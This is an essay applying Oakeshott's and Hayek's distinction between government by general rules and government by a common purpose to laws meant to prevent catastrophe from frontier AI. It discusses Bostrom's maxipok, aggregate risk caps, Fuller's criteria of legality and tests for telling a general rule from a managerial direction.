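# Governing catastrophic technology by general rules rather than by a common purpose

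## Two ideas of the state: common rules or a common purpose

A state that forbids reckless driving sets a condition on every journey but lets drivers choose where they go. A commuter and an ambulance crew follow the same rule on their way to different places. If the state instead requisitions the cars and sends their drivers to the front, officials choose the destination and each driver becomes a means of getting there. The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott (1901–1990) and the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) built their accounts of the state on this difference. They distinguished a state held together by common rules, in which citizens pursue their own purposes, from one held together by a common purpose, towards which the government manages them.

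Efforts to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can resemble either idea. A law against one dangerous way of building an AI system is like the law against reckless driving, while a national programme to make AI safe, with tasks for each laboratory and a ministry answerable for the result, is like the requisition. Most real proposals lie somewhere between, and the word "safety" covers them all. They are hard to classify partly because the same worry can be expressed as a constraint or as an objective. A constraint is a limit that a person can fully meet, as a driver does by staying under 50 kilometres an hour. An objective is a quantity to improve without a stopping point. Road deaths can always fall further, so an official whose job is to lower them always has a reason to issue another instruction.

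A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm so large that courts, compensation or ordinary recovery could not repair it, with human extinction the extreme case. Governments that fear such harm from AI worry mainly about frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime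 without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The Act's damage threshold is lower than the definition above requires, because insurers and courts can cope with a billion-dollar loss. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that attackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People still chose the targets and the damage was far from catastrophic, but the episode showed that AI could do harm through cyberattacks, one of the routes in the Californian definition.

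Emergency powers and compute thresholds are both common in plans to prevent such harm. An emergency power is legal authority to act outside the ordinary general rules for the length of a declared crisis. A compute threshold is the amount of computation used in training a model above which legal duties apply. It has at least the form of a general rule, but whether it counts as one depends on what Oakeshott and Hayek meant by a rule.

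### Oakeshott: civil and enterprise association

Oakeshott set out his version in *On Human Conduct* (1975) and returned to it in a 1983 essay, "The Rule of Law". An enterprise association, such as a firm, a charity or a football club, consists of people who have joined to achieve a shared goal, under managers who direct them towards it. Its rules serve that goal, and a sensible manager drops any rule that no longer does. The members of a civil association share only a body of rules, rather than a goal, and these rules set conditions on how each member pursues his or her own ends. Liberty Fund (2024) quotes Oakeshott's definition of civil association as a relationship "in terms of the acknowledgement of the authority" of a system of laws. He called that system by the Latin name *respublica* to avoid English words that already suggested a common project.

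The rules of a civil association are noninstrumental. A noninstrumental rule limits how anyone may act, and it binds whether or not it advances a common goal. Its opposite, a managerial direction, tells particular people what to do to achieve the director's aim. Law & Liberty's *Michael Oakeshott on the Rule of Law and the Liberal Order* explains that, for Oakeshott, people obey a command, which requires a specific act, but "subscribe" to a rule while doing whatever they had already chosen to do.

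Oakeshott also compared such rules to adverbs, because they govern how people act but let them choose what to do. In his example, as de Jongh (2019) relates it in *Public goods in Michael Oakeshott's 'world of pragmata'*, criminal law does not forbid killing or lighting a fire, but killing "murderously" and lighting a fire "arsonically". Grammar is similar, since it governs how people form sentences but not what they say. The political theorist William Galston found this implausible, objecting that murder is a noun and that peace is a goal of the law as well as a condition of it. He is right about the wording, since "murderously" adds little to "killing" except that the killing is unlawful. But the distinction holds without the adverbs, because a person who refrains from murder is still free to choose his or her own purposes, and a conscript or an employee on shift does not have that freedom.

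An older image for the same point comes from Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which compares laws to hedges, planted "not to stop travellers, but to keep them in the way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016) takes this to mean that civil laws keep citizens on the road without prescribing where they go. But Hobbes's chapter opens by giving the sovereign an end, the safety of the people, and it condemns any law that the people's good does not need. Whether safety is itself a purpose was therefore already an open question in Hobbes.

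Readers used to policy analysis are likely to find the theory's account of authority its strangest part. In a civil association, a law binds because a recognised office made it by a recognised procedure. It binds citizens who disapprove of it, and it binds even when obeying it does no good, as when a driver meets a red light at an empty crossroads. Oakeshott distinguished this "authenticity" of a law from its "rightness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he was clearer about what rightness is not than about what it is. He denied that it lies in a law's consequences or in a fair distribution of benefits, and he treated the qualities that the American jurist Lon Fuller demanded of law, such as publicity and generality, as marks of legality rather than of justice. That leaves rightness as a judgement about which obligations a community can properly impose, made in terms the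 community already recognises. The theory can therefore help someone drafting an AI statute to identify what kind of law it is, but it helps much less in deciding whether the statute should pass.

### Why compulsion makes the difference

Oakeshott did not object to people having goals in common. When a critic accused him of denigrating purposive association, he protested that this attitude was "nowhere to be found in what I have written" (quoted in Callahan, 2025, *Michael Oakeshott Goes Fishing*). A violinist who joins an orchestra plays what the conductor selects, but she loses no freedom because she chose to join and can resign. Her conduct still follows from her own beliefs about what is worth doing.

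Citizens cannot resign from a state in that way, and most were born into it rather than choosing to join. If the state is an enterprise, its subjects serve a purpose that other people chose for them, and whether they may stand aside becomes, in Oakeshott's phrase, "a management decision". They lose individual freedom, meaning freedom from legal subjection to the purposes of others, though they keep what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls agency, the bare capacity to choose, which even a heavily constrained person has. The closer a state comes to being an enterprise, the less room it has for activities "eccentric or indifferent to its purpose".

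Oakeshott's examples of states with a purpose run from seventeenth-century Puritanism and enlightened despotism to fascism and communism, but the argument would apply equally to a purpose that nearly everybody endorsed, including survival. Both kinds of state use force, and nobody may opt out of a civil association's criminal law. But a civil association coerces people to comply with conditions that apply to everyone, whereas a state with a purpose coerces them to contribute to a result. This difference has practical effects, though it may seem slight to an engineer whose research a new statute has just made illegal. That engineer may still turn to any other work, whereas an engineer under direction has to do the work assigned.

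### Hayek: grown and made orders

Hayek came to a similar view through economics. His three-volume *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–1979) begins with the idea of order, by which he meant a state of affairs regular enough that people who know one part of it can form expectations about the rest with a good chance of being right. Someone can make an order by putting each element in its place, as a general draws up an army for battle. Hayek used the Greek word *taxis* for this kind. An order can also grow from within, as the members of a society adjust to one another. He called this grown or "spontaneous" order *cosmos*, and the market was his main example of it.

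Each order has its own type of rule. In *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought*, Hayek (1968) defined *nomos* as a universal rule of just conduct that applies to an unknown number of future cases. It applies equally to everyone in the circumstances it describes, whatever the effects of following it on a given occasion. He used *thesis* for a rule that applies only to particular people or serves the ends of rulers. This roughly matches the division between private law, in which he included criminal law, and the public law that organises government. He conceded that the boundary is not sharp, since rules of the *thesis* kind "shade imperceptibly" into particular commands.

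Unlike Oakeshott's argument, Hayek's relies on knowledge. A made order draws only on the organiser's knowledge, while a grown order lets every member act on facts that no central office has, and lets strangers live in peace by agreeing on abstract rules without agreeing on ends. But Hayek wrote that an organisation is more effective where someone has to apply limited and known resources to a single set of goals. For AI, his argument seems to support both kinds of order. It supports organisation because a small number of companies train frontier models, on specialised hardware that officials can in principle count. It also supports a grown order because nobody yet fully knows what makes a model dangerous or how to make it safe, and the existing knowledge is scattered among many researchers.

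His view is less hostile to AI legislation than his reputation suggests, for two reasons. First, he allowed that an order nobody designed may rest partly on rules that someone deliberately imposed, so a statute can be part of such an order. He did think judges were more likely than legislators to produce the right type of rules, because precedent forces them to generalise. Second, he thought caution was a large part of reasonable conduct. He argued that people get by in a world they understand poorly by following rules that exclude whole kinds of action, whatever their foreseeable results, and that avoiding acts with unforeseeable consequences is as important to success as positive knowledge.

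### The words "nomocracy" and "teleocracy", and where the two men differ

Nomocracy is government that upholds general rules and has no overall goal for its subjects. Teleocracy is government that is organised to bring about a chosen result and treats rules and people as means to it. In a footnote, Hayek credited both terms to Oakeshott, who as far as Hayek knew had used them only in his oral teaching. The terms are nevertheless often attributed to Hayek. Oakeshott's lectures at the London School of Economics, published in 2006, support Hayek's account, since they define both terms, spelling the second "telocracy". The footnote is good evidence of where Hayek got the terms, though it does not rule out earlier uses by others.

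| | Common rules | Common purpose |
|---|---|---|
| How people stand to one another (Oakeshott) | Civil association | Enterprise association |
| What the government is for (Oakeshott) | Nomocracy | Teleocracy |
| How the order arises (Hayek) | Cosmos, a grown order | Taxis, a made order |
| What type of rule it needs (Hayek) | Nomos | Thesis |

The terms in each row of the table correspond only roughly. A cosmos is a pattern that emerges when people follow rules, whereas civil association is the relationship of people under those rules, whatever the pattern. In a passage from his lectures that Law & Liberty reproduces, Oakeshott also warns that a teleocracy can have laws, but treats the rule of law as having "no independent virtue" and as worth having only so far as it helps towards the chosen end. A government could therefore regulate AI through hundreds of carefully drafted statutory provisions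 and still be a teleocracy, if it stood ready to discard any of them as soon as they hindered that end.

Hayek and Oakeshott differ more deeply over what the distinction is for. Hayek used it to support a political programme. Econlib's *F.A. Hayek* quotes his thesis in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that people are likely to have the best conditions for achieving their aims when everyone may use their own knowledge for their own purposes under universal rules of just conduct. This recommendation rests on a prediction about what such rules will achieve. Chor-yung Cheung, a political theorist writing in Cosmos + Taxis (2014), observes that Hayek wanted to restate liberal principles so that they could serve as "practical guides", and that his defence of liberty is at times instrumental as a result. Oakeshott distrusted this whole approach. He remarked of Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944)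 that "a plan to resist all planning may be better than its opposite", but that it belonged to the same style of politics.

Oakeshott used civil association as an analytical concept, to understand what kind of thing a state is. Yet he ended "The Rule of Law" by calling the rule of law "the most civilized and least burdensome conception of a state yet to be devised". It is fair to say that he preferred civil association but declined to turn that preference into a political programme.

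If general rules failed to stop a disaster that central direction would have stopped, Hayek's forecast that rules work better would have been wrong where it mattered most. Oakeshott's classification would still hold, because a mobilisation that saved the world would still be an enterprise rather than a civil association. Someone judging an AI law can therefore use Oakeshott's concepts to classify it without first accepting Hayek's forecast.

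### Every real state is a mixture

The two ideas are ideal types, abstractions that no government has ever matched, and arguments that invoke these thinkers most often go wrong by treating them as two types of country. Oakeshott held that both belong to the character of a modern European state and that they have become, in words Callahan quotes, "contingently joined by the choices of human beings". He also had a practical reason for this view, which is that people have to make, amend and apply rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an actual government has to occupy buildings, keep records and collect taxes, and it will sometimes pursue policies and give orders to named people. Without police and similar powers, the rule of law would be no more than what Oakeshott called "a logician's dream". So a levy on AI companies, or a new office with inspectors, does not by itself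 show that a state has acquired a common purpose.

Critics have tried to use this admission against Oakeshott. Andrew Norris argues that civil association depends on conditions it cannot itself supply, and so cannot be self-sustaining in the way Oakeshott claimed. De Jongh replies that Oakeshott repeatedly denied that any state could be a pure nomocracy, though a few passages suggest otherwise, and that he asked readers to separate the "unavoidable qualification" of the rule of law from its corruption. This reply preserves Oakeshott's consistency, but de Jongh accepts that no formula fixed in advance separates qualification from corruption, and leaves the matter to political argument case by case.

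He does offer a rough scale by sorting the goods that a government provides. One is the system of law itself. Others are by-products of law. For example, a rule against polluting methods of manufacture makes the air cleaner while leaving each firm to make what it likes. A government supplies still others, such as bridges and hospitals, by doing the work itself or by ordering particular people to do it, and here the pull towards teleocracy is strongest. Even so, de Jongh finds Oakeshott's position compatible with an extensive welfare state, provided that the extra services do not come at the expense of the legal order and the equal standing of citizens under it. In AI, a general ban on releasing untested models would resemble the clean-air rule, and a public laboratory for testing them would resemble the bridges. An order to a named company to redirect its research would go further towards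 teleocracy than either.

Oakeshott told his students that the difference between nomocracy and teleocracy is "not between two different amounts of activity, but between two different kinds", and he placed the belief that government should do as little as possible on the "lunatic fringe" of modern political thought. A strict AI law with a large inspectorate might be closer to civil association than a light, friendly scheme in which a ministry steers a few favoured companies towards a national goal. People who cite Oakeshott in favour of deregulation have misread him, since deregulation does not produce nomocracy.

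A purely rule-based regime for AI is thus not available, and Callahan gives a reason not to try for one. Designing a state as a pure civil association is an instance of the rationalism that Oakeshott attacked, the habit of mistaking an abstraction for a blueprint. What matters is whether common rules or a common purpose predominates, and what shifts the balance. Oakeshott thought war was the main historical cause of the shift toward a common purpose, because it reduces the many things that people value almost to one. He also blamed the modern conviction that everything else should give way to productivity. Hayek pointed to demands for a just distribution of incomes, and to the fact that the same assemblies both laid down general rules of conduct and directed the business of government, until hardly anyone could tell a law from an instruction.

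Advanced AI could set off both mechanisms. If extinction is possible, preventing it seems far more important than almost any other good, much as winning does in wartime. The most natural institution to create is a single expert agency that writes the rules for frontier models and is also accountable to the public for preventing a disaster. That agency would have a strong incentive to treat its own rules as provisional. Over a few years, it could move from upholding conditions to managing companies through a series of reasonable exceptions, without any legislature having voted for the change.

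## Is preventing a catastrophe a common purpose?

Whether that drift corrupts the civil state or is part of its proper work depends on what kind of aim preventing a catastrophe is. If it is a common purpose, like winning a war or raising output, a government that adopts it has begun to turn its citizens into staff, however carefully it drafts the statutes. If it is part of maintaining any system of common rules, a strict law on frontier models raises no more difficulty in principle than a law against arson.

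### Survival as a condition of every purpose

The main reason for denying that survival is a purpose is that extinction would end every project, whatever its aim. Oakeshott insisted that real purposes are specific. He wrote that he could not want "happiness", but he could want to idle in Avignon or hear Caruso sing. As de Jongh explains, this makes "order" and "justice" too abstract to count as the goals of a state. Survival seems similar, because people need it for whatever else they want, and a state that protects it has not picked one way of life over another.

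Legal philosophers have said much the same about law in general. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that most people want to go on living, and inferred that any workable legal system will contain some rules that protect them, such as limits on violence. On this view, law is for people who intend to go on living, not for a suicide club. Maestri, a legal theorist at the University of Ferrara, builds on Hart and calls survival "a non-instrumental value", which is close to Oakeshott's term for the rules of a civil association.

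As it stands, the argument applies too widely. Food, energy and health are also conditions of nearly every purpose, and a government that took charge of securing them all would be running most of the economy. A condition of other purposes can also become a goal itself. A conscript, for example, defends something that everybody's plans depend on, but he is still under orders. De Jongh allows for this with a brief exception, "calamities aside". Order is too abstract to be a purpose until it is in danger, when it can become a concrete goal.

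Survival also differs from the chance of survival. Humanity will either survive the century or not, and every purpose depends on its surviving. The probability of survival could always be a little higher, so an official whose job is to raise it always has more to do. Much of the disagreement about AI law is over whether the state has undertaken to protect survival itself or to raise its probability.

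### Defence, epidemics and Oakeshott's ship

Defence and internal peace have been tasks of the civil state since Hobbes. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), Oakeshott describes governing as keeping subjects at peace with one another, "not the management of an enterprise". It deals with their activities only "in respect of their propensity to collide". De Jongh adds that Oakeshott treated armies, prisons, police stations and a diplomatic service as part of a system of civil law. Unlike bridges or pensions, these are necessary for the rules to last.

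Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration who wrote its AI Action Plan, has applied this thought to AI in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay for the newsletter Hyperdimensional that the Foundation for American Innovation also carried in May 2026. Ball opposes almost all AI regulation but makes an exception for catastrophic risk. He argues that large-scale death and destruction are bad, that companies have weak incentives to prevent damage far greater than they could pay for, and that national defence is "a key pillar of why we have a state". He adds that security agencies will involve themselves anyway once models can serve as weapons, so people who distrust the state should define and narrow its role before it tries to monopolise the technology. He wants private institutions to stand between the government and the laboratories.

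The argument from defence covers fewer cases than the word "catastrophe" suggests. Ball uses the word for extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an AI system, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants. He leaves out the possibility that a system might itself set out to kill or enslave humanity, because he is sceptical of it. Armies and police have always protected people from hostile people, so the argument does not extend to a laboratory that causes a disaster by accident. Defence is also an awkward justification for a rule-based regime, because Oakeshott thought war had done more than anything else to turn states into enterprises. Ball himself expects something similar, fearing that the security agencies "will go nuts" once they grasp what frontier AI is.

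For harm that nobody intends, an epidemic is a better model than an invasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing de Jongh, includes epidemic disease among the "public bads" that civil laws may redress without ceasing to be civil, though de Jongh's own examples are inequality, fraud and pollution. The method matters a good deal. A rule that anyone with a certain infection must stay at home only sets a condition on the sick person's conduct. A ministry ordered to bring infections below a target, by contrast, will close a particular school and tell a particular factory to make masks.

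De Jongh's example of the rule-based method is a ban on toxic chemicals in manufacturing. A toymaker who uses them breaks the law whether a child plays with the toy all day or only sleeps beside it. A ban on releasing untested models would work the same way. Such laws still have a purpose, and Oakeshott himself wrote of conditions "designed to prevent fraud or the pollution of the atmosphere". But the people under a law do not necessarily share a purpose just because the law has one in this sense.

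Oakeshott's best-known image of politics seems to support this side. In his lecture "Political Education" (1951), people sail a boundless sea with "neither harbour for shelter nor floor for anchorage, neither starting-place nor appointed destination". Ball took the title of a chapter on AI, "Neither Harbour nor Floor: Contemplating the Singularity with Michael Oakeshott", from the same sentence. Falck's *Romanticism in Politics* quotes the lecture as the centre of Oakeshott's thought. In this image, a common purpose would be a destination. The sailors have none and need only to stay afloat, so a state that prevents a catastrophe apparently does not acquire a common purpose by doing so.

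The next words of the passage are awkward for this reading: "The enterprise is to keep afloat on an even keel". Oakeshott wrote them more than twenty years before he made "enterprise" a technical term in *On Human Conduct*, so the word alone doesn't refute the reading. But the difficulty doesn't depend on the word. In fair weather the people aboard can do as they please so long as nobody drills through the hull. When the ship springs a bad leak, the captain orders all hands to the pumps, and the ship becomes an enterprise in the later sense too. Still, the image supplies a standard that a crew can meet, because sailors who have stopped the leak go back to their own affairs instead of pumping on to make the ship float higher.

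### Bostrom's rule and the missing stopping point

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule under which the work of preventing catastrophe would never end. He called it "maxipok", from "maximise the probability of an OK outcome". An OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe, which means either extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi connect the rule with Bostrom's earlier paper "Astronomical Waste", which argued that utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

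Suppose a government values a life at $10 million, a round figure near those that American regulators use, and counts only the 8 billion people now alive. Extinction would then cost $80 quadrillion, so a $1 billion safety measure would pay for itself if it cut the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 80 million. This result is not absurd, because the measure would cost 12.5 cents per living person, and people pay more than that for smaller benefits.

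If the government also counts future people, a much smaller reduction in risk justifies the measure. Suppose the population stays at one billion for a billion years and each person lives a hundred years. That makes 10¹⁶ lives. At the same price per life, the loss would be 10²³ dollars, so the $1 billion measure is worth the money if it lowers the risk by one in a hundred trillion (10¹⁴).

No experiment could detect a change that small. If an official claims that a new reporting duty, or a ban on publishing certain research, would produce such a change, the official cannot prove it and an opponent cannot refute it. With the whole future at stake, few people will want to gamble on the opponent being right. Officials can then justify almost any control, including the surveillance of everyone, which Bostrom has discussed. They may also be able to justify the opposite control. A reader of *Against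 Maxipok*, Forethought's January 2026 summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, complained that nobody knows whether slowing AI development or pressing ahead would reduce the risk. The calculation gives officials a reason to do either, but very little help in choosing between them.

A cost-benefit test has a stopping point. A government that counts only present lives should refuse a billion-dollar measure that reduces the probability of catastrophe by less than 1 in 80 million. Counting 10¹⁶ future lives moves that point so far out that no one could tell when a government had reached it. Maxipok has no stopping point because it does not weigh costs against changes in probability at all.

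The rule proves less about the state than this suggests. Bostrom addressed it to anyone pursuing the impartial good, and a philanthropist can follow it without compelling anybody. He also called it "at best" a rule of thumb, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Against Maxipok* pointed out. To turn it into a theory of government, one must add the premise that the state should pursue the impartial good on its subjects' behalf, which civil association rules out. But legislators can add that premise without knowing the philosophy. If they instruct an agency to minimise catastrophic risk, the agency has an objective, and its staff will reason much as Bostrom's rule recommends.

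De Jongh faced a similar difficulty over climate change, where the 2015 Paris Agreement gives states a common temperature goal. He accepted that runaway warming might threaten civil order at least as gravely as war does, and that such a threat would justify setting nomocracy aside for a time. This supports the view that prevention is a common purpose. But he saw no reason to assume that general laws enforced by the state are less effective than policy directed at a goal. Whether his argument holds for AI depends on whether rules for individual conduct can control the danger created by everyone's actions combined.

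### A limit for each actor, and the sum of the limits

Someone who wants to keep the state civil will reply to Bostrom that the state should impose a constraint instead of the objective. The law might forbid anyone to expose the world to more than a stated risk of catastrophe. A developer that stayed within the limit could get on with its own business, and officials would have no grounds for further orders.

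Suppose the law limits each actor to a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, that risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year. A more serious problem is that the risks add up across actors. If 1,000 actors each run the full permitted risk, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Over a century the chance is about 9.5 per cent, even though every actor obeys the law.

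| Actors, each running a risk of 1 in a million a year | Chance of a catastrophe in a year | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per cent |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 per cent |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 63 per cent |

These figures assume that the actors fail independently. If they all relied on the same flawed method, the total risk would be lower, and if they could only fail together, it would be no higher than one actor's risk. A legislator could hardly count on that. Ordinary law can usually ignore the total risk because ordinary harms are separate and repairable. Careless drivers cause a fairly steady number of accidents each year, and courts and insurers deal with them one at a time. Extinction would happen once and leave nobody to compensate, so people have reason to care about the total risk rather than each actor's share.

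The state could cap the total risk. To hold it to 1 per cent over a century with 1,000 actors, the law would have to allow each of them about 1 in 10 million a year. If the number of actors grew to 10,000, each share would shrink to 1 in 100 million. An office would have to count the newcomers, recalculate the shares and tell a company that what it did lawfully last year is now an offence. If that office could also give a larger share to a company whose research seemed more useful or whose safety team seemed better, the constraint would have brought back management, because the office would be distributing a scarce resource among named firms according to its own view of the public good.

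Fixing the cap by statute prevents part of this. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but only the legislature could change it, so the agency's staff could not tighten it merely because another reduction looked easy. Once the agency met the cap, its work would be done. A statutory cap therefore supplies the stopping point that Bostrom's rule lacks, but it does not settle who gets what share.

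A general formula might limit the total risk without officials having to judge which projects are worthier. The legislature could create a fixed number of equal permits and let holders sell them, or auction them to all comers. In 1990 the United States Congress took a similar approach to sulphur dioxide from power stations. It capped the total and allotted most of the allowances by formulas based on past fuel use, so officials did not have to decide whose electricity was worthier. But instruments can measure the sulphur dioxide leaving a chimney, and none can measure the probability that an AI project will end in catastrophe. Experts would have to estimate that probability project by project, which would bring back most of the discretion the formula was meant to remove. A formula can avoid this only where the law can tie permits to something countable that tracks the danger tolerably well.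 The usual candidate is the amount of computation a project uses.

A ban on specific acts is the most defensible rule if a few acts carry most of the risk. If nine-tenths of a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 came from a handful of identifiable practices, an effective ban on them would cut the total to 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 per cent over a century, without anyone having to allot risk among firms. Every firm would have the same duty, which would not change when another firm entered the field. Such a ban also fits Hayek's advice to exclude whole kinds of action in a poorly understood world, without calculating each case.

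Nobody has shown that the danger from advanced AI is concentrated in a few identifiable practices. If it is spread across ordinary research, a narrow ban will miss most of it and a broad one will stop the field. Legislators would also have to keep updating the list of banned practices. A parliament that had to add a new prohibition every month would be managing the industry as an agency does, but more slowly.

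Even a successful ban leaves some risk, and a state that stops at the ban has chosen not to minimise that risk. A follower of maxipok will find that choice indefensible. A defender of civil association has to admit that a government may decline the safest available policy because the last reductions in risk would deprive citizens of their standing as people with purposes of their own.

MacAskill and Assadi judge policies by their outcomes, yet they give this position some support. They imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioweapons from 1 per cent to nothing, but would lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, the status quo has an expected value of 99 and the world government a value of 95. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the better choice. MacAskill and Assadi think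 the rule goes wrong because it assumes that nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible, and so neglects futures in which humanity survives in a worse condition.

Their alternative would not produce a civil association either. They want people to work on any "grand challenge" whose handling could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. That objective is wider than avoiding catastrophe, and a government that adopted it would have more to manage. Their example does show that the form of a control belongs in the calculation. Someone who judges policies by their outcomes, and who expects temporary powers to become permanent, has reasons on those grounds to prefer a general rule.

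### Whether leaving developers alone is neutral

Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*, published in summer 2026, complains that private companies as well as governments can enlist people in a project they did not choose. Classical liberals usually oppose intervention because they expect competition to make everyone richer and fear that state control leads to tyranny. Yet the article observes that AI industry leaders regularly warn that AI may create a "permanent underclass". Many of them also believe that they are building the instrument of a world government. They got this idea from Bostrom, who used the term "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency" at the global level, and asked whether one AI project might get far enough ahead of its rivals to establish one. If these people are right about their own work, leaving them alone amounts to a "top-down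 project to remake the world".

The quoted phrase comes from Ball's essay, where it referred more narrowly to the hope that AI might one day perform the core functions of the state. That hope attracted him as a libertarian and frightened him as a conservative. Stanger (2026) makes a related charge about the present in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, arguing that citizens increasingly read, deliberate and decide through AI while a few private firms write the rules of that system without them.

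Ball told Compact that he did not think a singleton was likely, and that the best precedent was the Industrial Revolution. He said it remade the world in ways no one could have predicted, and much of this was "done to people rather than by them", but in the end it was for the better. He granted that a reasonable person at the time would not have been crazy to oppose it.

Ball expects what Hayek called a cosmos, an order that nobody designed, while Compact fears a taxis, an order that someone imposes by design. Thousands of inventors, mill owners and railway companies made the Industrial Revolution, and none of them chose how it would turn out. If AI develops in that way, laissez-faire will have enormous effects that nobody chose, and "project" is the wrong word for it. If one company gains a decisive lead and uses it to settle how everyone else will live, the word is accurate. Goldstein and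 Salib (2026) share some of Ball's confidence. In *Liberalism Forever*, they argue that writers who see only a narrow path to a good future underestimate how well the institutions of market democracies have avoided crises predicted in the past. This record is only limited evidence, because any society that can look back on its past crises has survived them.

Employees and customers may leave a company, but nobody can leave the results of a catastrophe or a singleton, and Ball's reply does not address this problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes civil association as resisting domination both by a state with a collective purpose and by private people who impose their preferences on others. A government that forbids a developer to impose a grave risk on everyone is therefore preventing a collision, which Oakeshott counted as the proper business of governing, rather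 than taking up a rival project. Compact's objection is a good reason to have such rules, but it does not show that the state should take over the developers' project.

Ball's own precedent, the Industrial Revolution, supports the same conclusion. Parliament passed Factory Acts, which regulated hours and conditions of work, and Truck Acts, which required employers to pay wages in money instead of goods. Neither set of laws dictated what mill owners produced, and De Jongh notes that Oakeshott discussed both as examples of the rule of law.

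## How to tell a general rule from a managerial direction

Factory Acts are easy to classify after nearly two centuries. A new AI bill is harder to classify because it may contain a flat prohibition, a duty to file reports and a clause that lets an agency do whatever it thinks necessary. Anyone judging such a bill should therefore consider each of its duties separately. The most useful guide is Lon Fuller (1902–1978), a Harvard Law School professor who spent much of his career studying the difference between making law and managing people.

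### Fuller's eight criteria

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller tells the story of King Rex, who wants to be remembered as a great lawgiver and fails in eight ways. Rex begins by deciding disputes one at a time, and nobody can find a pattern in his decisions. He writes a code but keeps it secret. A later version contradicts itself, and another gives his subjects ten seconds to reach the throne room when he summons them. When he has a workable code, he amends it constantly and ignores it in his own judgments.

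In *Natural Law as Professional Ethics*, the legal philosopher David Luban (2000) lists the eight requirements that Fuller drew from these failures. Laws should be general, public, clear and fairly constant. They should not be retroactive or contradict one another, and people should be able to obey them. Officials should apply them as announced.

A manager must meet most of Fuller's eight requirements too, since staff cannot follow secret or contradictory instructions. On Luban's reading, only generality and officials' commitment to their own announced rules separate law from managerial direction. A shop manager who has told the staff that the shop closes at six may keep it open until eight on a busy evening. But if a statute lets shops trade until eight, the police may not fine a shopkeeper for trading at seven because the street is crowded. Fuller thought government by law rests on an assurance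 that officials will judge citizens by the rules they have announced, and that citizens have no duty to obey a government that breaks this assurance completely.

Luban corrects Fuller by pointing out that managers can also act retroactively. Fuller thought they never do, because no manager orders someone today to do something yesterday, but an employer may well decide to dock workers' pay for tools they broke last month. An agency that fines a developer for a release that was lawful at the time is behaving like that employer.

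Oakeshott drew much the same distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded a law that is secret, retroactive or tailored to help or injure particular people as a disguised command. Hayek held that law should be certain as well as general. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argued that the best measure of certainty is the disputes that never reach a court because the outcome is plain as soon as the parties look at the law.

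### Six questions

These requirements, together with the distinction between a constraint and an objective, yield six questions to put to any legal duty.

1. Did the lawmaker publish it in advance?
2. Does it address anyone who does a certain thing, without naming persons?
3. Does it limit how people act without assigning them tasks?
4. Can a person fully meet it?
5. Does an independent court decide by the text whether someone has broken it?
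6. Does it bind the officials too?

People can plan around a duty only if they can read it beforehand, so a secret or retroactive duty is not a general rule. AI examiners have good reason to keep their test questions secret, because developers could train a model to pass any test whose questions they had seen. A measure with secret questions still counts as a general rule if it makes public what the examiners will test for, how they will score it and which scores are too high. A rule can also change too quickly for anyone to know it, as when a regulator rewrites its requirements every week. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, considers a more extreme case, rules that AI systems might write and adapt in real time, and concludes that they would lack the generality and publicity of law and would amount to arbitrary power.

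A statute can be aimed at one target without naming it. In 1902 Germany set a special tariff for brown or dappled cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level that spent at least a month each summer above 800 metres. The clause mentioned no country, but its drafters meant it for Swiss cattle and wanted to avoid giving the same rate to Germany's other trading partners. The social theorist Roberto Unger, as Paul Craig explains in *Formal and Substantive Conceptions of the Rule of Law*, argued that general rules make power look impersonal when it is not, and the cattle clause is a small example. An AI statute could likewise target one company by imposing duties on any company with a certain type of board that trained a model above a certain size before a certain date.

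Two checks catch most such clauses: whether the duty would also fall on a newcomer who did the same thing next year, and whether each part of the definition relates to the danger. The altitude where a cow spends the summer has no bearing on any harm from importing it, and the make-up of a company's board has little bearing on what its model can do. A law that applies to only four or five companies because only they train such powerful models passes both checks.

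A duty that names the party it binds is a managerial direction rather than a general rule. A court order can name a company without failing this test, because a judge who orders one company to withdraw an unlawful model is applying a rule that already existed. The 2024 United States statute that required the sale of TikTok contained both a direction and a rule. It named TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, but it also created a general category of apps under the control of foreign adversaries, which could have stood alone as a rule. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the statute as it applied to TikTok, so a measure can fail this test and still be valid law.

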